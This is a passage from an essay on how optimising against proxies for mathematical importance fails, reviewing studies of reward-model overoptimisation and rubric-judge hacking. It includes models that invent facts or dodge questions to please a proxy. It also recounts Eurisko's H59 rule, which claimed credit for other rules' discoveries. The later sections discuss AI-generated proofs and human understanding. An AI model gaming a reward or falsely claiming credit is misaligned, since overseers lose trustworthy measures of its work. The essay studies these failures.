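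*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for this curve in reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the highest true quality reachable by optimising a proxy grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Increasing M from a thousand to a million would therefore raise that limit by only about 41%. They conclude that optimising against a reward model is much like choosing among normally distributed values with noisy information, the case described at the start of this section.

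A judge of mathematical importance would probably be a language model with a list of criteria, and such judges also fail when output is selected by them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model to satisfy one judge on medical questions and had a stronger judge mark the same answers every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

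Training with the stronger judge helps only partly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges assessing the answers without the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the criteria, which rewarded complete coverage more directly than they penalised wordiness and factual mistakes. A judge can therefore apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. *Checking the Checkers* also describes training against judges that reason before scoring. The resulting answers also fooled the stronger model used as a check.

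The true score need not fall, which is the most important correction to Gao and colleagues. Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026) trained small models with a penalty for moving too far from their starting point. True quality levelled off instead of collapsing, but by the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy's score had no matching gain in quality.

Their experiment also shows that the useless part of a score depends on the proxy. Neither of their two reward models checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up. Two judges of importance who overlook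 different flaws might likewise fill a library with different kinds of worthless mathematics.

### When the goals of mathematics come apart

Tao argues that the goals of mathematics used to advance together but may diverge if AI pushes very hard on one of them. The goals he lists are solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training students, adding to shared knowledge and creating works of lasting beauty.

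Tao tries to define the goal of problem solving, and his successive attempts show how hard the measure is to repair. If the goal is to solve as many problems as possible, people will produce many wrong solutions. If the solutions must also be verified, machines can produce correct proofs that nobody understands. If authors must also explain the proofs clearly, the explanations can become too smooth. A human author tends to slow down, apologise or change notation where the argument was difficult, which tells readers where to pay attention, and a polished text may hide those places. Tao therefore adds that other mathematicians must absorb and accept the result, and finally that it must become part of the standard theory of its field. These last two requirements depend on slow work by a community, which authors and their tools can't do alone.

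The selection model supports only part of this argument. Suppose that two goals are normally distributed and correlate at 0.71. If we choose the best of a million projects by the first goal alone, it will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on that goal and 3.4 above average on the other, so the second goal still benefits. Imperfect correlation alone would not make the goals diverge in Tao's stronger sense. That could happen if the goals compete for time, as when mathematicians check a flood of new proofs instead of writing textbooks or teaching, or if machines can reach one goal without achieving the others along the way. Both seem likely when proofs are easy to produce and readers are scarce, so Tao is probably right.

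### How a measure can survive

A measure can still work under selection if its errors are bounded. Suppose a result's score never differs from its importance by more than B. The result with the highest score scores at least as high as the most important result in the pool, so it can be at most 2B less important. If B is 1 and the most important result has an importance of 4.9, the selected result has an importance of at least 2.9, however large the pool.

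Capping the score is easier than limiting the error, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents their catastrophic case, but they warn that a cap can mislead when the true differences are enormous. On a scale from 0 to 9, a result that deserves a 1 can still receive a 9, the same score as the Riemann hypothesis.

Mild selection also helps. We could pick at random from the top 1% of a pool of a million instead of taking the winner. This lowers expected importance from 3.4 to 1.9 if the error is normal, but raises it from 0.06 to 1.2 if the error is heavy-tailed, so it is a good choice when we don't know which kind of error we have. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI systems that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable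 system produces a catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

People can also correct the proxy as they go. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model over k equal rounds would raise the final true score by βd log k, which is about 1.1βd for three rounds and 2.3βd for ten. Retraining reduces the damage from leaving the tested range but not the damage from noise. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining helped, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

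Corrections can help even when they cover only some of the output. In some of their training runs, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the true score for a random share of answers, and penalised answers whose proxy score was far too high. They varied how often they checked while keeping the expected penalty the same. Frequent checks with mild penalties worked better than rare checks with severe ones, which were hardly better than no checks. Per check, random checks were as effective as checks aimed at suspicious answers. For mathematics, this suggests that experts should regularly read a random sample of the results selected by a score, rather than investigate an occasional scandal.

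### Which proxies meet these conditions?

The five proxies for importance differ in how well they satisfy these conditions:

| Proxy | Are its errors limited? | Is selection mild? | Can people correct it often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Mostly, if experts use a short scale | Yes, since experts can read only a few results | Yes, by asking other experts |
| Citation counts | No, since a ring or a program can add as many as it likes | No, since the rewards go to the top 1% | Slowly, since citations take years to arrive |
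| Link to a named conjecture | Partly, if people chose the list in advance | Less and less, since AI can attempt thousands of problems | Only while good new problems appear |
| Downstream use | No, since 9,000 special cases can count as 9,000 uses | So far, since few rewards depend on it | Slowly, since some uses take decades |
| Computed features | Only if the score caps extreme values | No, since a program can score millions of candidates | Yes, if experts keep supplying new judgements |

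Better design could improve computed features more than other measures. Gangloff's score uses percentiles, so the enormous prime could score no higher for its ratio than any other theorem in the top percentile. This limits the effect of each feature, but a search could still find worthless theorems that do well on all 15.

Expert opinion does best on all three conditions, partly because experts are slow. If they read 50 results a year, they can't directly choose the best of a million. But a company could collect their ratings, train a model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to choose. The proxy would then be a reward model, and nobody would have checked its highest scores for errors.

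## What has happened when mathematics was produced to a measure?

Computer programs have used scores to choose mathematical ideas since the 1970s. The early programs were far too weak to produce more papers than people could read, but their programmers could inspect them and see exactly how a score succeeded or failed.

### AM's rules of thumb

AM, Douglas Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford, invented concepts and made conjectures but didn't prove anything. It began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb (Lenat, *AM*, 1976). Some rules estimated how interesting a concept was. Others proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and AM repeatedly took the task with the best supporting reasons. It discarded dull concepts, kept mildly interesting ones as notes on other concepts, and gave the best ones full entries that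 it could build on.

One of AM's rules was that if objects failed a test ten times as often as they passed it, a weaker test might be more interesting. AM found very few pairs of equal sets, so it weakened its test for equality. One weaker version checks only whether two sets have the same number of elements, which is a first step towards numbers. Another rule was to look at the inputs that give a function its most extreme values. Applied to the number of divisors, this rule picks out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are essentially the primes. It also picks out numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12 and 60, a kind of number Ramanujan had studied in 1915.

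AM eventually conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. According to Lenat, it found nothing new to the world purely on its own, though it inspired a little new mathematics.

AM then had difficulty in the fields it had uncovered. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to its apparent inability to find powerful new rules for those fields. It had to judge number theory largely with rules that Lenat had written for sets and for concepts in general, so it was using its scores outside their tested range.

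Lenat later concluded that AM's early success had also depended on Lisp, its programming language. AM made new concepts by altering short Lisp programs, such as by swapping one function for another. These changes often produced something meaningful because Lisp is so close to mathematics. AM's rules were therefore applied to candidates that were already good, much as Gangloff's scores were applied to theorems already in Mathlib. We should treat the AM story with a little caution, since Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's written account made the program look more uniform and general than it was.

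### A rule that took the credit

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could invent and revise its own rules of thumb. It gave each rule a worth between 0 and 1,000, depending partly on how useful the rule had been. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first rules it invented, H59, quickly reached 999. At first he couldn't work out why, but then he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a highly rated conjecture.

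This was hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard in it. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. The record of which rules had contributed to a discovery was a decent proxy for usefulness until a rule could write to it. The H59 case is only one anecdote, but it's unusually clear evidence because we know the exact mechanism.

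Eurisko found subtler loopholes in a war game about designing fleets of spaceships. When a ship lost crew, the number on board fell to the next lower power of 10, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, but Lenat thought little of what it had found applied to real naval design. He didn't mind, since his goal was to win the tournament, but this would matter to someone who used the game to learn about ships.

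In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand concepts. It rated 200 of them interesting, and Lenat agreed after looking at them. But it found no powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory, so it made little progress on the problem that had stopped AM. Lenat also helped it a great deal. During the war-game runs, he reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He claimed about 60% of the credit for the first tournament win.

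### Conjectures that people wanted to settle

Graffiti, a computer program that Siemion Fajtlowicz developed at the University of Houston in the 1980s, produced conjectures for other people to prove. It stored a collection of graphs and numerical properties of each, and proposed inequalities between the properties. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a graph, counted in edges, is never larger than the graph's independence number, which is the size of the largest set of points with no edge between any two of them. In a path of three points, for example, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

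An inequality had to hold for every stored graph, but that test alone would let through endless dull variants, such as the same conjecture with 1 added to the right side. Fajtlowicz therefore added a filter called Dalmatian, which keeps a new bound only if, for at least one stored graph, the bound is tighter than every bound already on the list. The variant with 1 added is never tighter than the original, so the filter rejects it. When somebody disproved a conjecture, Fajtlowicz could add the counterexample to the stored graphs, and Graffiti would then make no conjecture that failed for that graph.

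Even a false conjecture could be worth having. Graffiti generated a conjecture that a mathematician had already proposed: the number of colours needed to give neighbouring points in a graph different colours is at most the rank (the number of independent rows) of the table that records the graph's edges. In 1989 Noga Alon and Paul Seymour found a graph with 64 points that needs 32 colours but whose table has rank 29. The possible gap between the two numbers is closely related to the log-rank conjecture, a well-known question about how much two computers have to communicate. Mathematicians have published dozens of papers on Graffiti's conjectures.

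Like AM, HR invented concepts, but it used a much smaller set of construction rules and several explicit scores. Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh named it after Hardy and Ramanujan. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes five of the scores. Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct a concept, so a four-step concept scores 1/4. Applicability is the share of known objects that are examples of the concept, so "prime" scores 25/100 among the numbers from 1 to 100. The other three scores are higher for concepts that have few inputs, concepts that are used in later constructions, and concepts whose examples differ from those of other concepts.

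HR's best-known invention is the refactorable number, a whole number divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. HR conjectured that odd refactorable numbers are always squares, and the proof is short. An odd refactorable number must have an odd number of divisors. The divisors of a number n come in pairs, d and n/d, unless n is a square, so only squares have an odd number of them. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had already defined refactorable numbers in 1990. The editors of the standard encyclopedia of number sequences found 17 of HR's sequences worth including, but few people have needed them since.

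Graffiti probably did better because its conjectures used properties that graph theorists already cared about. Its filter only had to remove false and redundant statements, and mathematicians picked the ones they wanted to work on from the rest.

### A measure that evolved

In these systems people wrote either the measure or the rules for changing it. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead had a language model evolve the measure, in a system called Fermat. Fermat starts with a few concepts, can combine them into definitions and conjectures, and passes the conjectures to an automatic prover. It has many possible moves at each step, and a short Python program scores how interesting each concept is. Over 64 rounds, GPT-4o-mini wrote variations on the best of these programs. In one version, the model also periodically picked out useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse.

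The researchers judged each scoring program by how many of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook it led Fermat to rediscover in a minute. The table shows the averages when Fermat started with basic arithmetic.

| How Fermat chose what to develop | Textbook items found |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 |
| HR's applicability score | 5.7 |
| Scores that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 6.5 |
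| HR's comprehensibility score | 8.6 |
| Evolved scores | 22.4 |
| Evolved scores that reused pieces of code | 24.0 |

The evolved scores clearly did better than the others, although 24 items are only 13% of the list. The difference between the last two rows means little, because the results of four runs varied widely. When Fermat started with only zero, equality and the operation of adding 1, it found about 10 items using the evolved scores, compared with 8.2 using comprehensibility.

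Even the best evolved scores overvalued equality. The concept is useful at the beginning, but its high score led Fermat to produce many redundant or empty statements about it. GPT-4o's scores had a similar fault, since they rewarded long constructions and many connections, which led the program further and further into concepts that weren't on the list.

The list also limits what we can conclude. People had chosen all 180 items, so Gangloff is only partly right to group Fermat with systems that learn what is interesting from their own exploration, independently of what people select. A valuable concept that wasn't in the textbook would have earned no credit. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn to rediscover known mathematics, but it can't show whether the same scores could be used to identify a good new idea.

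### AI and human accounts of eleven problems

Companies don't train their systems on a published score for importance, so we can only look in the work itself for signs of what they aim at. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI and human texts about the same 11 problems, including the unit distance problem and Erdős problem 728. It compared each AI text with up to five human papers of similar length, from a total of 58.

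Ding scored the texts with programs trained on other papers. One program learned to tell papers that prove theorems from reviews, mostly by their words and pairs of words, and its score measures how strongly a text emphasises settling a problem. The next table gives the difference between AI and human texts in standard deviations of the human papers' scores. Positive numbers mean that the AI texts scored higher.

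| What the text emphasises | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later work | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

These differences are large and fit Tao's worry that AI companies treat open problems mainly as tests to pass. But the comparison isn't quite fair. The human papers worked on problems that AI systems later reported settling or advancing, so many of them had only partial results, and mathematicians with partial results have every reason to describe the limits of their methods and what is left to do. Five of the problems also had only one human paper each, and a standard deviation can't be calculated from a single paper, so the exact sizes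 of the differences deserve little weight.

Company publicity probably explains part of the gap. Five of the 11 problems come from a single OpenAI release, and Ding mostly used structured summaries of the AI work, which put the result first. Complete AI texts were available for five problems, and on those the difference in emphasis on settling the problem was only 0.05. The other differences kept their direction, but only the difference in generality could be distinguished from zero. Ding also used different measures for this check, so we can't attribute the whole change to the summaries.

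The gap in explanation may not be only a matter of publicity, since the First Proof referees found a similar weakness in complete solutions. Their finding seems to be better evidence than word counts, though it covers only ten problems.

### Narrower topics and unread papers

Rewards can also change which subjects people study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics in AI-assisted work was 4.63% smaller, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. One likely reason is that AI tools work best on questions with plenty of data, so researchers move towards those questions.

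The study doesn't prove that AI caused the extra success, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first. It also didn't cover mathematics, where proofs usually don't require large datasets. Most of the AI use it measured was older machine learning rather than systems that write proofs.

A similar pull may still exist in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other areas. Someone who wants an AI success therefore has a reason to choose Erdős problems. But Alon, who has solved a few dozen of them, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. If other specialists do the same, they may spread out into subjects where AI is weaker. Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger. AI papers could connect more fields, as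 Ding found, while mathematicians as a group studied fewer topics.

Bloom has also noticed on his Erdős site that people without the background to check a proof now ask an AI system to write one, check it and turn it into a paper of 100 to 200 pages. He told Quanta Magazine that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." A person who only wants to say that a famous problem is solved has little reason to make the paper shorter. This is one mathematician's observation, not backed by a count of the papers, but he runs the site where many of these solutions appear.

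### Results that people took further

Quanta Magazine also gives good evidence that mathematics made for a score can lead to further work. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want a famous conjecture settled, and its counterexample for the unit distance problem settled one. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks and also used related techniques elsewhere.

Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's site, does this kind of work regularly. He says AI should get most of the credit for many of his recent papers, because the ideas weren't his. He tries to understand each idea, then simplifies and generalises it, and he thinks the resulting proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

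This pattern is older than language models. Lenat's thesis mentions a theorem prover called SAM, whose developers noticed that one of its intermediate results was a significant theorem about lattices, a type of ordered structure. In 2021 a team from Google DeepMind and two universities trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from others. It predicted the property surprisingly well, so the mathematicians looked at which properties the network relied on and conjectured a formula. They found counterexamples to it and proved a corrected version. The network's accuracy gave the mathematicians a reason to look for a theorem, but nobody had to treat it as a measure of the theorem's importance.

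In all of these cases somebody understood the machine's output well enough to choose what to keep. Barkeshli and colleagues include a similar step in their criteria for systems that discover mathematics by themselves. The system should select a few of its proposals as discoveries and give reasons, and independent tests, including human evaluation, should confirm the choice.

### Observed and predicted distortions

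The following table lists the distortions observed or predicted for each proxy. Some of the observed cases come from outside mathematics or from small experiments, and most of the predictions concern rewards that don't exist yet. For example, nobody's career has depended on how often Mathlib uses a theorem, so the lack of cheating there is only weak evidence that people wouldn't cheat if it did.

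| Proxy | Observed | Only predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Answers to medical questions that satisfied an AI judge without being better | Proofs that win high ratings by reading smoothly |
| Citation counts | Citation rings and paid citations | AI papers that cite each other in huge numbers |
| Link to a named conjecture | Correct proofs that miss the intended question, and long papers that nobody reads | Theories linked to famous problems by empty equivalences |
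| Downstream use | A rule in Eurisko that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries | Thousands of special cases added to raise a theorem's count |
| Computed features | Redundant and empty statements in Fermat | Enormous calculations and theorems with unnecessary conditions |

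## What becomes of importance when no expert can follow the work?

The best-known theory that most experts could not follow came from a person, Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University. In August 2012 he posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. He said the theory proved the abc conjecture, one of the main open problems in number theory.

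### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than r, but there are exceptions. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is only 30. The conjecture is that, for any ε > 0, only finitely many of these sums have c larger than r¹⁺ᵋ.

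A stronger version, in which c is always less than r², would prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which shows why number theorists want a result like this. Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and that a, b and c have no common factor. The three powers have the same prime factors as a, b and c, so r is at most abc, which is less than c³. Applied to these powers, the stronger version gives cⁿ < r² < c⁶, so n is at most 5. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s.

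Specialists took Mochizuki seriously because he had proved a well-known conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck in the 1990s. But his new papers relied on a lot of his earlier work and on terms he had invented, such as "Frobenioid" and "Hodge theatre". Mathematicians held workshops on the theory in Oxford in 2015 and in Kyoto in 2016, but few who attended could explain the proof afterwards.

In March 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days discussing it with Mochizuki in Kyoto and concluded that he had no proof. Their objection concerns Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, the inequality from which he derives the abc conjecture. His argument compares quantities measured in different copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that matching the copies consistently introduces so much uncertainty about the sizes that the inequality becomes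 empty, like the claim that a person is between a millimetre and a kilometre tall. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that his theory must keep apart.

Neither side has persuaded the other. A journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. In 2025 he supported translating the theory into Lean, though by the end of that year nobody had formalised the disputed inequality. If a full translation passed Lean's checks, it would show that the proof works. A failed attempt might not resolve the dispute, because his supporters could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory.

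The proxies for importance conflict here. The theory's link to a named conjecture is about as strong as it could be, and Mochizuki's reputation and the journal's acceptance also count in its favour. But outside a small group, most number theorists remain unconvinced and few people have used the theory. Its most prominent application is a 2022 paper that claims a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mochizuki is one of the paper's five authors, so it would count as a tenth of an outside use under the discount that Bérczi and colleagues apply.

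All of this depends on Corollary 3.12. If it is wrong, the theory loses its link to the abc conjecture, the main reason anyone outside the group studied it. Doubt about correctness has therefore kept mathematicians from judging the theory's importance, whereas a computer has removed that doubt for the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the Riemann proof has taught so far

Number theorists understood the Riemann hypothesis and why it mattered long before anyone proved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if it is true. The proof turned those conditional results into theorems without anyone having to read it first. Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* how he compiled all 175,187 files of the Lean proof. A second checker, written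 independently of Lean's own, then accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and statements on which the main theorems depend.

It is much less clear what mathematicians can learn from the proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard was excited by the news but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, from the Croatian news site srednja.hr, reports that Alpöge himself has admitted he understands the proof only in part.

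Tao said in March that mathematicians value problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI concluded in late November that the proof was too long, too broad and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas that would help elsewhere.

Digestion has been fast, though. The table uses figures from Rubinstein and Root.cz's Czech news report, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

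| Version of the proof | Length |
|---|---|
| First Lean proof, 20 November | 17.4 million lines |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages, with gaps |
| Shortened Lean proof, 25 November | 76,000 lines |
| More readable Lean proof, 25 November | About 300,000 lines |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages |
| Account by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the two shorter Lean proofs with Claude. Any score based on the length of the known proof would have fallen by 99.6% in five days, although the theorem was the same. The readable version is about four times as long as the shortest, so shortening a proof does not necessarily make it clearer.

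At the pace of the First Proof referees, thirty specialists could read Naskręcki's account in about five days. They would have needed about 1,070 days for the 250,000 pages first discussed, a figure Alpöge has since apologised for joking about. Reading time is therefore no longer the main obstacle. But AI wrote much of these accounts, and Root.cz reports that no independent human review of them is complete. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević also turned the Lean code into an article within days. Slijepčević told srednja.hr that they had used a lot of AI and some understanding of the relevant mathematics.

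The outline of the argument is already clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into 14 components, which amount to one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is that, over long stretches of x, as far out as we like, weighted counts of the primes up to x exceed their expected values by hardly more than x^0.5. A zero of Riemann's function with real part 0.6 would produce an excess of about x^0.6, which is ten billion times larger when x is 10¹⁰⁰. So no zero can have a real part above 1/2. The zeros in question come in pairs mirrored across the line where the real part is 1/2, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either.

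The estimate comes from building objects that are highly divisible and then limiting their size. In a simple case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0. The objects in the proof are far more complicated. They come from long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For primes up to x, a chain has about √x lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

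The shorter accounts for human readers do not fully prove this estimate. Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis but does not derive the key arithmetic bound. Mathematicians can therefore explain how the theorem follows from the estimate, but do not yet have a short explanation of why the estimate holds.

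People have begun to extend the method anyway. On 29 November, a group called Axiom Math announced a version for the zeta functions of two families of number systems, with a formal proof that assumes three published theorems. If this extension is a sign of importance, it came before anyone fully understood the method, whereas understanding usually comes first.

People may be unable to follow a proof even when a human wrote it. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is right, it will hardly change anyone's confidence in the theorem, but it might explain the theorem better.

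### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a positive mass, and it was still open in late November.

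A committee of five outside experts accepted the existence proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. The experts could make that judgement, which Lean can't, because the proof builds on a literature that people wrote and can still read. The value of the new method is harder for any committee to judge while nobody knows whether it helps with the mass gap.

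In all these AI results, experts could understand the question. Bernhard Riemann posed his in 1859, and physicists had calculated with Yang–Mills theory for decades before anyone proved that it exists. Even Mochizuki's theory, which has its own vocabulary, is meant to prove a conjecture that can be stated in one line. No AI company has yet released a theory that answers only questions posed by a machine, so the disagreement about how to value one is still one of principle.

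### If importance means human understanding

If, as Thurston thought, mathematicians succeed only by helping people understand, then a theory that nobody has understood has no importance yet. Ng (2026) repeats one of Thurston's examples in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*. People new to computers might print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then find they have no use for it because they really wanted understanding.

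Several mathematicians defended similar views at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, in a discussion published as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*. Alex Kontorovich said that theorems have no intrinsic value, only the value mathematicians give them. Ravi Vakil pointed out that brilliant mathematicians have had ideas that went nowhere because they could not convince anyone else of them.

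*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues that a proof can have a correct formal version and still fail to do what mathematicians need proofs for. It cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would ruin mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. For the first few days, the Riemann proof was much like an answer from Rav's oracle.

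Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that a proof can be valuable without being correct. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem is a good example. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later, but he used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. Appel and Haken built on the same method when they proved the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians could use Kempe's method, even though his proof was wrong, because they could follow it. Mochizuki's critics have found it much harder to get anything useful from his proof.

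Based on this view, Tao proposes that journals publish a result only if its authors show that they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof is not finished. Tao places the most value on a much later stage, when mathematicians replace the first proof of a result with the right one.

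In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) doubts that explaining machine proofs can give mathematicians a meaningful role. Tao published an explanation of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said it reported thoughts that an AI system had generated. Weinreich compares this to an old trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to get either two draws or a loss and a meaningless win.

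A speaker could pass Tao's test in the same way, by repeating an explanation that a machine wrote. But the trick fails once someone asks the novice to explain a move, and a talk is a fairly good test of understanding if the audience asks questions that the speaker has not prepared for. Weinreich also seems to go too far in suggesting that the source of an explanation spoils it, since students get most of their explanations from other people and many come to understand the subject well.

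If a theory's importance is the human understanding it provides, then theories that nobody yet understands all have zero importance for now. Mathematicians would still have to decide which of them to work through first, so they would have to predict how much understanding each would eventually provide and how many years of work it would take. When nobody can follow a theory, predicting these things is no easier than judging its importance.

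This view also has trouble with mathematics that works before anyone understands it. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli considered the equation x³ = 15x + 4, which has the solution x = 4. The standard formula gives the solution as

∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

and nobody could say what the square root of −121 was. Bombelli calculated with it anyway. He found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. More than two centuries passed before mathematicians had a clear picture of these numbers as points in a plane, but they got correct answers from them in the meantime.

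Bombelli could at least follow his own steps. If an AI system used a theory nobody can follow to design a faster MRI scan, and doctors confirmed that the images were accurate, patients would benefit immediately. A defender of Thurston's view could say that the scan is important but the theory is not, at least until someone understands it. But if two such theories competed for the computing time needed to develop the next scanner, the hospital would want to know which was better, and this view would give it no way to choose because neither theory would have any importance yet.

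### If some structures matter to anyone

The opposing view is that some mathematics is important regardless of who looks at it. Barkeshli and colleagues take a position of this kind when they score a theorem by the lengths of its statement and simplest proof, since their formula does not refer to a reader.

The history of algebra makes this view appealing. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, contrasts two treatments of equations of degree five and higher. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois explained which equations can be solved that way by studying the symmetries among their solutions. Klainerman says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. But Siméon Denis Poisson, who assessed Galois's paper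 for the French Academy of Sciences in 1831, could not follow it, and it was not published until 1846, fourteen years after Galois died. If importance is human understanding, Galois's theory had almost no importance in 1831. It seems more natural to say that the theory was already important and Poisson failed to see it.

Klainerman also believes that mathematics is an objective reality, because we can no more change the properties of mathematical objects by wishing than we can those of physical objects. He may be right, but this shows only that mathematical truth does not depend on us. The fact that a certain 41-million-digit number is prime is as objective as anything Galois discovered, but far less important. Klainerman thinks that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, though technically impressive, teaches us little about real fluids. Anyone who thinks that importance is also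 objective has to say which structure makes some truths more important than others.

Efficiency is one candidate, but it rates enormous primes too highly and depends on which axioms we choose. Euclid took as an axiom the parallel postulate, which says when two lines meet. John Playfair later popularised a replacement, that through a point not on a given line there is at most one parallel to that line. Given Euclid's other axioms, each statement implies the other. If we start from Euclid's version, its simplest proof is the statement itself, so its efficiency is 1, and Playfair's version becomes a theorem with a higher score. If we start from Playfair's version, Euclid's gets the higher score, even though the geometry is the same.

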